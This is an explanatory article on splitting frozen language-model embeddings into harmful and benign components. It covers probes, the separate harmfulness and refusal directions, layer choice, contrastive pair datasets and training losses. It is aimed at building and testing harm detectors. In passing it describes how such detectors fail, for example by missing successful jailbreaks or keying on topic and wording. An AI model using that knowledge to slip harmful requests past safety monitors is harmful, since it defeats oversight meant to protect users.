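# Splitting a frozen embedding into harmful and benign components

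## What it means to split a frozen embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from an input such as a sentence or a photograph. It mixes many properties of the input, such as its topic, wording and language, and often whether somebody is asking for help with something harmful. Splitting an embedding means computing two new vectors from it, one that varies with a chosen property, here harmfulness, and one that keeps the rest. The network stays frozen, and training changes only the small maps that do the splitting.

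Two questions serve as the running example. The Python question is "How do I kill a Python process?" and the spyware question is "How do I kill the antivirus process on my flatmate's laptop so my spyware stays hidden?" Both ask how to stop a running program, which programmers call killing it, but only the spyware question asks for help in wronging someone. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, collected 250 safe prompts that look unsafe on the surface, and for "kill a Python process" they wrote "kill a person" as the unsafe contrast. Their contrast keeps the wording but changes the topic. Harmful intent is nearly the only difference between the Python and spyware questions, because they share a topic.

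### From a sentence to a vector, and from a vector to two

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two vectors to a token's vector, one that draws on earlier tokens (attention) and one from a small network that works on that token alone. Attention can bring information from the whole prompt into the last token's vector, so researchers often use that vector as the prompt's embedding, written here as $e$.

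Every layer yields a different $e$ for the same prompt, so the choice of layer matters. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) fits a direction that points towards harmful prompts and computes the cosine between that direction and the prompt's vector, where zero means no alignment. For harmful prompts the cosine is near zero through roughly the first eight layers, so a split at layer five would have little harmful signal to separate. The cosine then rises steadily through the middle layers and reaches about 0.4 or more at the end. For benign prompts it stays around zero throughout.

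A model is frozen when its weights, the numbers set during training, no longer change. A split usually applies two linear maps to the frozen model's embedding $e$. A linear map is a table of weights $W$ that turns one vector into another, where each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. The harmful component is $h = W_h e$ and the benign component is $b = W_b e$. Because $We_1 - We_2 = W(e_1 - e_2)$, the difference between two outputs of a linear map depends only on the difference between the two inputs. The embeddings of the spyware question and the Python question differ by one vector, and $W_h$ and $W_b$ determine how that difference appears in each component.

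The outputs of such a map form a subspace, which is the set of vectors reachable by adding and scaling a few fixed directions. In three-dimensional space, a line or plane through the origin is a subspace. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a vector. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

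### Sorting inputs is not dividing a vector

A probe labels the spyware question as either harmful or benign, while a split returns two vectors, a harmful component and a benign component, for every input. Even the Python question has a harmful component, which should look like that of any other innocent question. The spyware question also has a benign component, which should look much like the Python question's.

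Sorting frozen embeddings into harmful and harmless often works well. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on the final layer of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B reached F1 scores (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of harmful and harmless text. The probes have 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the model's own. The paper concludes that safety information in the model is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the two classes. That may be right, but a linear probe on one of this model's vectors needs only about four thousand weights. Good scores from probes three thousand times larger are stronger evidence that the information can be read from the vectors than that it is linearly separable.

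High accuracy also doesn't show that a probe has found harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer vectors of seven open models and got over 98% accuracy on prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 43% on two sets of harmful prompts that the probes had not been trained on. They then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the form ("How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread"), and the probes still classified most of the rewrites as malicious. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the safe prompts from XSTest, the source of the Python question. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

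If we built a harmful component from the direction one of these probes uses, it would respond to phrasing and to words like "kill", including in the Python question. Information about wording, which belongs in $b$, would then be in $h$.

### Three aims, and how a split can fail with one good half

A split has three aims:

1. Each component carries its own property: $h$ tells harmful from harmless, and $b$ keeps topic, wording and the rest.
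2. Neither carries the other's. The topic should not be legible in $h$, nor the harmfulness in $b$.
3. Together they lose nothing, so that $h$ and $b$ suffice to rebuild $e$.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) sets out closely related aims for a frozen language model under the names sufficiency, controlled leakage and completeness. Adapted to the harmful component, the sufficiency condition is $I(Y; h) = I(Y; (h, b))$, where $I(Y; h)$ is the mutual information between harmfulness $Y$ and the component $h$, or how much knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The condition means that once $h$ is known, $b$ adds no further information about harmfulness. If $h$ and $b$ were both copies of $e$, the condition would hold and no information would be lost, but there would be no separation. The second aim therefore needs its own condition.

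A split can fail even when its harmful component is faultless. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, where the first records the topic and the other two both go up when a request is harmful. The Python question is (3, 0, 0) and the spyware question is (3, 1, 1). Let $W_h$ keep the middle number and $W_b$ keep the outer two. The harmful components are then (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which separate the two questions perfectly and contain no information about topic. Adding $h$ to $b$ gives back $e$ exactly. But the benign components are (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1), which are still enough to identify the harmful question. The split fails because the embedding records harmfulness in two numbers and $W_h$ keeps only one of them. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they could easily record harmfulness more than once.

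This is generally called leakage. *Mitigating Semantic Leakage in Cross-lingual Embeddings via Orthogonality Constraint* (2024) uses the term in work on separating a sentence's meaning from its language. In practice, leakage means that a high detection score for $h$ is no evidence about $b$, which has to be examined separately.

Farzam and colleagues do not aim for zero leakage between their components, which are a prompt's goal and its framing. They point out that if the two were fully independent, any goal could go with any framing and still make a coherent prompt, which is false. Harmfulness is similarly tied to topic, since questions about spyware are more often ill-meant than questions about pasta. A benign component that keeps the topic will therefore predict harm somewhat better than chance on everyday data, and not all of that is a defect. But if the component also predicts harm among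 questions on the same topic, the topic can't account for it.

### Why leave the model alone

One reason to freeze the model is to save compute, since the large model runs only once per input and everything trained afterwards is small. The other is that the results then describe the model people are actually using. *Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) points out that after fine-tuning the whole model on a task, nobody can tell whether the information was already there or came from the fine-tuning. With the weights fixed, whatever a probe reads from the embedding must already have been in it, and the same is true of whatever a split separates.

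Their experiment also shows how much information a frozen embedding retains beyond what its model was trained to capture. They altered ImageNet photographs in 30 ways (blurring, noise, colour shifts, overlays, painterly styles) and trained a small network to name the alteration from the embedding alone, with "unaltered" as a 31st answer. Accuracy exceeded 93% for all six image models. It was lowest, at 93.05%, for SimCLR, whose training encourages embeddings that don't vary with cropping, blurring or colour distortion. When one small network had to name both the object and the alteration, its accuracy on objects barely changed. For the image-text model CLIP, it was 84.43%, against 84.56% when the network named only objects. So one vector can hold information about both style and objects, and a network can read both with little interference. This is encouraging for separating the two, but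 a network that reads both from a shared layer has not separated them.

Freezing also has a drawback, since no map can recover information the model has discarded. A linear probe identified the alteration 88% of the time from SimCLR's second-to-last layer, but only 72% of the time from the final layer, which reduces about a thousand numbers to 128.

One use of a split is detection, where $h$ is fed to an alarm in the hope that a component without information about wording will not trigger it on the Python question. Another is removal, where $b$ is passed on in place of $e$. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses a related but more invasive method, which finds a toxic subspace and deletes it from some of the model's weights. This needs no retraining, but it changes the model itself.

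The remaining purpose is interpretation, which means finding out what a model represents and where. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took harmless instructions and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the model's vectors along a harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but the model tended to keep answering no when they pushed along the direction associated with refusing. This intervention matters because a property can be readable from a vector without the model using it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats readability and use as separate claims that need separate evidence. Splitting a frozen embedding, on its own, supports only the claim about readability.

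Researchers split embeddings by other attributes before they turned to harmfulness. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021) adapted methods for removing gender bias from embeddings to toxic language. DREAM, from the same year, divided multilingual sentence embeddings into a meaning part and a language part that add up to the original. PISCO, the method of *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (2023), separated style from content in image representations. By 2026, this work had extended to jailbreak prompts, which frame a harmful request so that a model will comply. ReDAct, by Farzam and colleagues, separated the request from its framing.

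### The assumption that properties add up

Why should two tables of weights be able to do any of this? The usual answer is an assumption: that an embedding is roughly a sum, with one vector for each property of the input. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes a model's internal state in just this way, as a total of concept vectors. For the running example it would read

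$$e \approx u_0 + u_{\text{topic}} + u_{\text{wording}} + u_{\text{harm}},$$

where $u_0$ is an average common to all inputs. If the harm vectors fill one subspace and the others fill a second, and the two subspaces share nothing but the origin, then (once $u_0$ is subtracted) every such sum comes apart in exactly one way, and linear maps can do it. If the subspaces overlap, no linear map can say which property the shared part belongs to.

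According to *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, by Trager, Perera and colleagues, a set of embeddings is an exact sum of this kind if and only if the difference between any two of them does not depend on what the two inputs have in common. To test this, one can subtract the Python question's vector from the spyware question's, then subtract the vector for a question about picking the lock of one's own shed from the vector for one about picking the lock of the neighbour's shed while he is away. Leaving aside incidental wording, both subtractions should give the same vector.

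Exact additivity is a strong requirement. Ten topics, each in a harmful and a harmless version, make twenty embeddings, which generally span twenty dimensions but would fit into eleven if they were exactly additive. Trager and colleagues note that embeddings generally don't meet this requirement, but that the nearest additive approximation is easy to compute from averages. In CLIP, the approximation was often good enough to use. On one dataset of objects in various states, they replaced 28,175 caption vectors with 360 additive parts, and accuracy at naming both object and state rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. They also show a case where addition fails. When an image generator is given "a green house", the noun changes what "green" means, and no fixed vector for "green" captures that change.

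A split can work without exact additivity. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes additivity from two other properties that are also called linearity: separability, which is all a linear probe needs, and a shared direction, which means that changing a property always moves the embedding in the same direction, though not always by the same distance. A shared direction is enough to clean the benign component, because a $W_b$ that sends that direction to zero removes the harm difference from every pair, however large the difference is. Separability does not guarantee that the harm difference can be removed this way.

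A direction shared by examples in one setting may not carry over to another. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image models to see whether going from "two" to "three" moves the embedding the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within each of these settings, they found a consistent direction in every model. Across settings, the direction carried over better than chance in 46.9% of comparisons, and in only 18.3% for the change from dry to wet. Models with stronger directions within settings also tended to share them more between settings. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction in language models varies between categories of risk. A map trained on spyware questions may therefore use the wrong direction for questions about poison. Giving $h$ several directions instead of one might capture some of that variation, but it could also capture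 benign content.

The evidence is against linearity as a universal law. Lee and colleagues list properties that models represent in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, and numbers in addition problems, which lie on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version, on which every feature is a clean and universal direction, "almost certainly false" for language models of the current type, but grants that directions approximate some features well. There is evidence of linearity for harm-related features, as the survey's catalogue of linear findings includes detoxification and harmful behaviour. But Lee and colleagues also observe that many papers invoke linearity to justify their tools without testing it, often relying on results for a different layer or feature. On their account, a claim of linearity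 can be true or false only if it names a model, a layer, a property and a dataset.

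## Choosing the property, the layer and the training pairs

Training pushes a map towards whatever separates its examples, so the labels on those examples determine what ends up in the harmful component. "Harmful" can mean a request that would hurt somebody if the model complied, a prompt that the model refuses, or any prompt from a dataset of bad requests. These definitions usually give the same label, but they differ on prompts like "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about trading that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuses, and on every jailbreak that works.

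### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat software wraps the user's instruction in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the instruction to end the user's turn and start the model's. Zhao and colleagues compared the vector at the last token of the instruction with the vector at the last token of the template. Both vectors can draw on the whole instruction through attention. But when they left out the template tokens after the instruction, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-Chat-7B, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Part of the decision to refuse seems to form while the model processes the template.

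To find out what each position encodes, they averaged the vectors of harmful prompts that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless prompts that it accepted. These averages can't separate harm from refusal, because the two sets of prompts differ in both, so the informative prompts are the ones the model handles wrongly. At the instruction's last token, harmful prompts that the model had accepted lay mostly on the harmful side, and harmless prompts that it had refused lay mostly on the harmless side. At the template's last token, both groups lay on the opposite sides, though in Llama-2 this happened only in the later layers. Subtracting the averages gave a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, and on Llama-2 the cosine between them was only about 0.1.

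It is easy to accidentally train a component that tracks refusal instead of harmfulness. Suppose somebody takes harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of plainly bad requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and reads the vector at the end of the template, as much earlier work did. The model refuses nearly all of the AdvBench prompts and accepts nearly all of the Alpaca ones, so a component that tracked only refusal would fit the training data almost perfectly and do well on held-out prompts from the same two sources. In use, it would flag the question about trading options. It would also miss successful jailbreaks, the prompts a detector is most needed for, because the model has accepted them and their vector at that position is close to those of harmless prompts. Labelling prompts by whether the model refused them would cause the same error.

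The separation has held up in newer models, with qualifications. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model where the average harmful and harmless prompts lie about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. But refusal depended on harm in only two of the paper's four models. In a third it depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was indeterminate. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a classifier on diffusion language models, which fill in a masked response over several steps. Its scores followed harmfulness more than refusal, but a tenth of the harmless requests that the model refused scored above 0.917, so information about refusal probably also affects the scores. Zhao and colleagues studied only models with 7 and 8 billion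 parameters, and they call their result an existence proof.

Even a label that means only harm covers many kinds of harm. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, while the refusal directions averaged 0.89. They then moved prompts from that category backwards along various harmfulness directions and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model answered "no" every time with the category's own direction, 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning, and 52% of the time with the average over all categories. A training set therefore has to include the kinds of harm the component is meant to cover.

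### How many dimensions harmfulness needs

The number of rows in $W_h$ sets how many numbers $h$ contains, and so how many directions it can keep. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm in the CatQA dataset, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons. Each probe's weight vector $w_k$ is a direction in the model's space. If the 55 directions pointed much the same way, one dimension might be enough.

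To measure this, they placed the weight vectors side by side in a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that captures the most squared length across all the vectors, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the square root of the squared length that direction $i$ captures. The effective rank $K$ is the smallest number of directions whose share of the total reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$:

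$$K = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2} \geq \tau\right\}.$$

If the singular values are 10, 2 and 1, their squares are 100, 4 and 1. The largest square accounts for 100/105, or 95.2%, of their sum, so $K = 1$ at $\tau = 0.95$. At $\tau = 0.99$, the same matrix has $K = 2$. For the 55 probes, Shah and colleagues found $K = 1$ at $\tau = 0.95$ in every layer except the second-to-last.

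Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, used the same formula on the same model and found several directions. They fine-tuned the model to refuse jailbreaks and recorded its vectors at the first generated token before and after fine-tuning. Then they fitted the linear map $W$, plus a constant, that best predicts the new vector from the old one. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so they decomposed $W - I$. When they trained on examples of refusals, the effective rank of $W - I$ was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the end. It kept rising to the last layer when they trained on pairs of better and worse answers instead. The largest direction predicted refusal, and smaller ones responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories.

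These results are compatible because the matrices describe different things. Shah and colleagues counted directions that separate harmful questions from safe ones in a finished model. Pan and colleagues counted directions along which further training moved the model's vectors, and they point out that an ability the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, may not appear among them. Some of their directions also concern framing, which belongs in $b$. *PluriHarms* (2026) decomposed a set of prompt embeddings directly and needed 119 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, which reflects how varied the prompts were in every respect.

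None of these figures settles how large $h$ should be. The 55 probes all used the same ten Alpaca prompts as their safe class, and that alone pulls their weight vectors together. Write each vector as $w_k = s + d_k$, where $s$ is what separates CatQA questions in general from those ten prompts and $d_k$ is specific to one kind of harm. Suppose the 55 specific parts are all at right angles to one another and to $s$, and $s$ is five times as long as each of them. The largest direction then accounts for

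$$\frac{55 \cdot 25 + 1}{55 \cdot (25 + 1)} = \frac{1376}{1430} \approx 96\%$$

of the squared length. The effective rank is 1 at the 95% threshold, although every kind of harm has a direction of its own.

Some of the paper's results suggest that something like this happened. When Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched CatQA's broader categories no better than chance. The words that scored highest on the probes included "culprit" and "terrorism" but also "say", "top" and "Halifax". When they deleted each probe's direction from the model's vectors and trained a new probe, average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. If $h$ kept only one of those directions and $b$ kept everything else, a new probe could still detect harm, or whatever else distinguishes CatQA from Alpaca, almost as well from $b$.

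How much remains outside the main direction also depends on how the embedding is formed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports the same kind of test on four instruction-tuned models. It uses AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). After the main direction was removed, a newly fitted direction averaged 0.598 when the embedding was a mean over the prompt's tokens, and 0.780 when it was the last token's vector. One dimension may therefore be nearly enough to hold the harmful component of the averaged embedding, but not that of the last token's vector.

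It is sensible to start with one dimension and add more while a retrained probe can still detect harm from $b$ among prompts on the same topic. Each extra dimension may also remove benign content from $b$. This risk looks small for the main direction, which was on average 82 degrees from the direction in which benign prompts vary most across twelve models.

### Which layer and which token

Accuracy on data from the training sources is a poor guide to which layer to use. The probes of Shah and colleagues scored around 0.9 in nearly every layer on held-out data from CatQA and Alpaca. On harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless school maths problems, which came from neither source, the average fell to 0.65 and scores varied between layers. The probes detected the HarmBench prompts well in the intermediate layers and less well towards both ends. The five best of the model's 32 layers were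 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24. For Qwen2-7B they were 2, 14, 15, 18 and 19, so a layer chosen for one model can't be assumed to suit another.

Later layers have a stronger harm signal but also a stronger refusal signal. The rise in the harm signal that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* found in Llama-3.1-8B also appears in Mistral, OLMo and Qwen models. But *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layer 9, by a little under one standard deviation. The change that accompanies refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. It stayed almost at right angles to the harm direction throughout, so a linear map could in principle separate the two even in late layers. *HARC* (2026) offers some support for this, since it found that the two directions diverge most in late layers in Llama-3.1-8B. But if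 the labels don't clearly distinguish harm from refusal, the map will learn the larger signal more easily.

A split in the middle layers would also have less language information to keep out of $h$, which is another reason to try them. In the multilingual model, a probe identified a prompt's language 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. Whether one harmful component can serve every language is disputed. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes harm detection as shared across the languages it covers, while *Minionese* (2026) finds that harmfulness subspaces differ between languages, even though probes can detect harm in all but those with the least training data. Until that is resolved, it is safer to include training pairs in each language the split has to handle.

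The best layer for $h$ may not be the best one for $b$. Farzam and colleagues found that the signals for a prompt's goal and its framing peak at different depths. Both components must come from the same $e$ to rebuild it, so the choice of layer is a compromise.

The evidence on token position is clearer. Zhao and colleagues tried every position from just before the end of the instruction to the end of the template. When they averaged over layers 9 to 20, only the instruction's last token (the question mark in the spyware question) put both accepted harmful prompts and refused harmless prompts on the correct side in all three models.

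### Building pairs that differ in one property

Contrastive pairs train the maps to ignore particular differences. A pair for training $h$ should contain two equally harmful prompts about different things, such as the spyware question and a question about poisoning a neighbour's dog. A pair for training $b$ should contain a harmful and a harmless prompt on the same topic, such as the spyware and Python questions. Ordinary datasets contain few such pairs, so somebody has to write them.

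GoalFrameBench, the dataset that Farzam and colleagues built to train ReDAct, is a worked case of how to do this at scale. Its two properties are the goal of a prompt (what the user wants) and its framing (the story or style around the request). With a harmless goal such as stopping a Python process, one framing might be a scene in a film script and another an email to the IT department. They built the dataset as follows:

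1. Start from seed prompts: jailbreaks with harmful goals from an earlier study, and benign prompts from a public collection called JailbreakBench.
2. Fix the framing and vary the goal. GPT-4.1 rewrites a prompt to pursue a different goal while keeping its story, style and tone.
3. Fix the goal and vary the framing. GPT-4.1 writes a new scenario around the same request.
4. Do both for harmful and for benign seeds, which gives four groups of prompts and 5,286 prompts in all.
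5. Add each goal as a plain request with no story around it, which brings the total to 6,269.
6. Pair up prompts that share a goal but not a framing, and prompts that share a framing but not a goal. This yields 86,824 goal pairs and 89,419 framing pairs.
7. Downsample so that the four groups have equal weight in training.

The pairs far outnumber the prompts because each prompt is paired with many others. For example, twenty prompts with the same goal and different framings make 190 pairs. On average, each prompt in GoalFrameBench belongs to about 28 goal pairs. The 86,824 pairs therefore contain much less information than the same number of independent pairs would, and randomly dividing them into training and test sets would put the same prompts in both. Holding out whole goals and whole framings avoids this overlap.

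The method relies on GPT-4.1 to leave the fixed half unchanged. If a rewrite meant to change only the framing also softens the request, training on the pair makes the goal component ignore a real difference. Pairs that vary harm carry a similar risk. Turning the Python question into the spyware question also adds a flatmate, a laptop and a dozen words, and with enough such pairs $h$ could end up measuring length. Some pairs should therefore have an equally long and detailed harmless question, such as one about stopping the antivirus process on one's own laptop before reinstalling it.

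### How many prompts are enough

Farzam and colleagues also ask when a set of pairs covers the two properties. They prove that if there are finitely many goals and framings, and each one appears in at least one pair of the right kind, then the pairs preserve the information in the original sample about how common the different goals and framings are. To help with planning, they add a condition on sample size. Let $|A|$ and $|B|$ be the numbers of possible goals and framings, $p_{\min}$ the probability of the rarest one, and $\delta$ a tolerance for failure. If prompts are independent random draws and

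$$n \geq \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \max\left(\log\frac{|A|}{\delta},\ \log\frac{|B|}{\delta}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ every goal and every framing appears in the sample at least once. The reason is that a goal with probability $p$ is absent from all $n$ draws with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. Adding up these small chances over all goals and framings bounds the chance that any is missing.

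With 100 goals, 50 framings and $\delta = 0.01$, the larger logarithm is $\log(100/0.01) = \log 10{,}000 \approx 9.21$. If the rarest goal or framing appears once in 200 prompts, $n$ must be at least $200 \times 9.21$, or about 1,843 prompts, to give full coverage with a probability of at least 98%. Rarity matters much more than the number of goals. Halving $p_{\min}$ would double the requirement, while doubling the number of goals at the same $p_{\min}$ would add only about 140 prompts.

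This condition ensures that each goal appears at least once, but training needs at least two prompts with the same goal and different framings. With the same 1,843 prompts, the bound on the chance that some goal or framing appears fewer than twice is about 15%, compared with 1.5% for not appearing at all. Farzam and colleagues avoid the problem by generating several variants of each seed, which is better than relying on random sampling.

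Harmfulness has only two values, so any dataset with both harmful and harmless prompts covers it. But the maps can still learn the wrong split, even from a dataset with many prompts of each kind and every topic of interest.

### When topic passes for harm

Imagine a training set of 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, on two topics:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 90 | 10 |
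| Cooking | 10 | 90 |

A classifier that used only the topic and labeled every security prompt harmful would be right 180 times out of 200. A 90% score on this set is therefore no evidence that a component is related to harm.

A small calculation shows how topic can affect the estimate of $h$. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 2 for security and 0 for cooking, and the second is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Topic therefore moves the embedding twice as far as harm does, which is plausible for a model trained mainly to predict text. If 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones are about security, the average harmful prompt is (1.8, 1) and the average harmless one is (0.2, 0). The simplest method would use their difference, (1.6, 1), as the direction for $h$, and its topic component is larger than its harm component.

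A prompt's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in that direction. The Python question, at (2, 0), scores 3.2, and a question about poisoning a dinner guest, at (0, 1), scores 1. The halfway point between the two averages scores 2.1, so the component wrongly flags the Python question as harmful and misses the poisoning question. With 50 prompts in each cell, the averages become (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so topic no longer affects the score.

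Carelessly formed pairs have the same problem. The 100 harmful prompts make 4,950 possible pairs, and in 4,050 of them both prompts have the same topic. A component that recorded only the topic would therefore have the same value for both prompts in 82% of the pairs meant to teach it harmfulness. GoalFrameBench requires each pair to share one property and differ in the other, which leaves only the 900 pairs that cross topics. But each of those pairs includes one of the same ten harmful cooking prompts, so any oddity in those ten will strongly affect what the component learns. If the data had no harmful cooking prompts and no harmless security prompts, topic and harmfulness would be perfectly correlated, and no choice of loss could separate them.

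Empty cells are common because people often take harmful and harmless prompts from different sources. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, every harmful prompt came from CatQA and every safe one from Alpaca, so a prompt's source predicted its label perfectly. Pairing AdvBench with Alpaca has the same defect, and it also leaves the cell for harmful prompts that the model accepts almost empty. The same two-by-two count works for any suspected confounder, including source, length, language and refusal.

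If writing new prompts is too expensive, an alternative is to filter existing ones. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) starts from 161,430 prompts labelled harmful in the WildJailbreak dataset. A classifier that uses only word frequencies separates them from the dataset's benign prompts, and each round of filtering keeps the half that it separates least well. Removing near-duplicates and requests that AI judges considered infeasible then left 13,527 prompts. The filtering makes vocabulary a much weaker clue to the label and also weakens the link between label and topic. But a benign prompt mislabelled as harmful is especially likely to survive the filter, because it looks benign to the classifier. The labels come from the dataset, with no separate check that each prompt is harmful, so anyone who trains a split on a pool like this should check a sample by hand.

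## What each training loss does

Good pairs do not produce a split by themselves. Training also needs a loss, a number that falls as the maps improve. For a split, it is usually a weighted sum of several terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{orth}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} + \lambda_{\text{cls}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}.$$

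The terms stand for invariance, similarity preservation, reconstruction, orthogonality and an optional classifier. The designer chooses the weights $\lambda$, and gradient descent adjusts $W_h$ and $W_b$ to lower the total loss. Few systems use every term. A useless solution can minimize any one term perfectly, so designers usually add a term to rule out the useless solution of another.

A two-dimensional embedding is enough to show what each loss does. Let the harm direction be $u = (1, 0)$ and the topic direction be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A prompt with $s$ units of harm and $t$ units of topic has the embedding $su + tv$, where $t = 1$ means computer security and $t = -1$ means cooking. The Python question is then $v$, the spyware question is $u + v$, a question about boiling pasta is $-v$, and a question about poisoning a dinner guest is $u - v$. The correct split returns the harmful component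 $h = su$ and the benign component $b = tv$. Much of the difficulty arises because $u$ and $v$ are not at right angles (their cosine is 0.6).

### Invariance

The invariance loss penalises a component that changes between two inputs sharing the property it should track. Let $P_h$ be the equal-harm pairs, which train $h$, and $P_b$ the same-topic pairs, which train $b$. The squared-distance form is

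$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{|P_h|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_h}\lVert W_h(e_i - e_j)\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|P_b|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_b}\lVert W_b(e_i - e_j)\rVert^2.$$

The invariance loss depends only on differences between embeddings, so training pushes each map to send those differences to zero. In the example, the two equal-harm pairs both differ by $2v$ and the two same-topic pairs both differ by $u$, so the loss is zero exactly when $W_h v = 0$ and $W_b u = 0$. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) describes the same mechanism in image networks that are still in training. A small map on top of the network meets the invariance objective by collapsing the directions in which paired inputs differ, which keeps the network underneath from losing them.

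*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) points out that sending every input to the origin trivially makes paired inputs agree, which minimises the invariance loss. Training can also drift towards this solution without reaching it. For example, dividing every weight by ten cuts the squared loss by a factor of a hundred but leaves the information in the components unchanged. A low invariance loss therefore means little unless something else fixes the scale. PISCO, the style-and-content method from *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations*, prevents the content map from shrinking to zero by setting its number of rows in advance and requiring them to have length one and lie at right angles to one another.

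The other common form, InfoNCE, prevents collapse by comparing each pair with non-matching inputs. For $K$ prompts, each with a partner $h_i^+$ of equal harmfulness, the loss on the harmful component is

$$\mathcal{L}^{h}_{\text{NCE}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(\langle h_i, h_i^+\rangle/\tau)}{\exp(\langle h_i, h_i^+\rangle/\tau) + \sum_{j} m_{ij}\exp(\langle h_i, h_j\rangle/\tau)}.$$

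Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product, usually of vectors scaled to length one, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The mask $m_{ij}$ is 1 when prompts $i$ and $j$ differ in harmfulness and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the probability that a simple classifier would pick the true partner from among the candidates, so the loss is low when the partner is much more similar to $h_i$ than the other candidates. A matching term does the same for $b$. With the partner and 32 candidates of the opposite label, a collapsed $h$ makes all 33 equally likely and gives a loss of $\log 33 \approx 3.5$. If $h$ is one vector for harmful prompts and its negative for harmless ones, the loss is almost zero.

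The mask, which Farzam and colleagues include, matters a great deal for a property with only two values. The standard loss has no mask, so it treats every other input in the batch as a non-match, including prompts with the same harm label. In a balanced batch of 64, this adds 31 candidates with the same label as the partner. If $h$ records only harm, it can't separate them from the partner, and the loss can't fall below $\log 32 \approx 3.47$. Training would then push $h$ to record whatever else the two partners have in common, such as their length or category of harm.

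InfoNCE can also be low when the harmful component contains the topic. Suppose that $h = (0.8\,s', 0.6\,t)$, where $s'$ is 1 for harmful prompts and $-1$ for harmless ones. Partners have equal harmfulness and opposite topics, so their inner product is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. The closest non-match has the same topic and opposite harmfulness, which gives $-0.28$. At a temperature of 0.1 and with 32 non-matches, half of them on the same topic, the loss is about 0.06, even though the second number reveals the topic. The squared-distance loss for the same $h$ is $1.2^2 = 1.44$ per pair. Farzam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a temperature approaching zero, training with their full loss makes each component determine its own factor. This example is consistent with that guarantee, which allows a component to contain other information as well.

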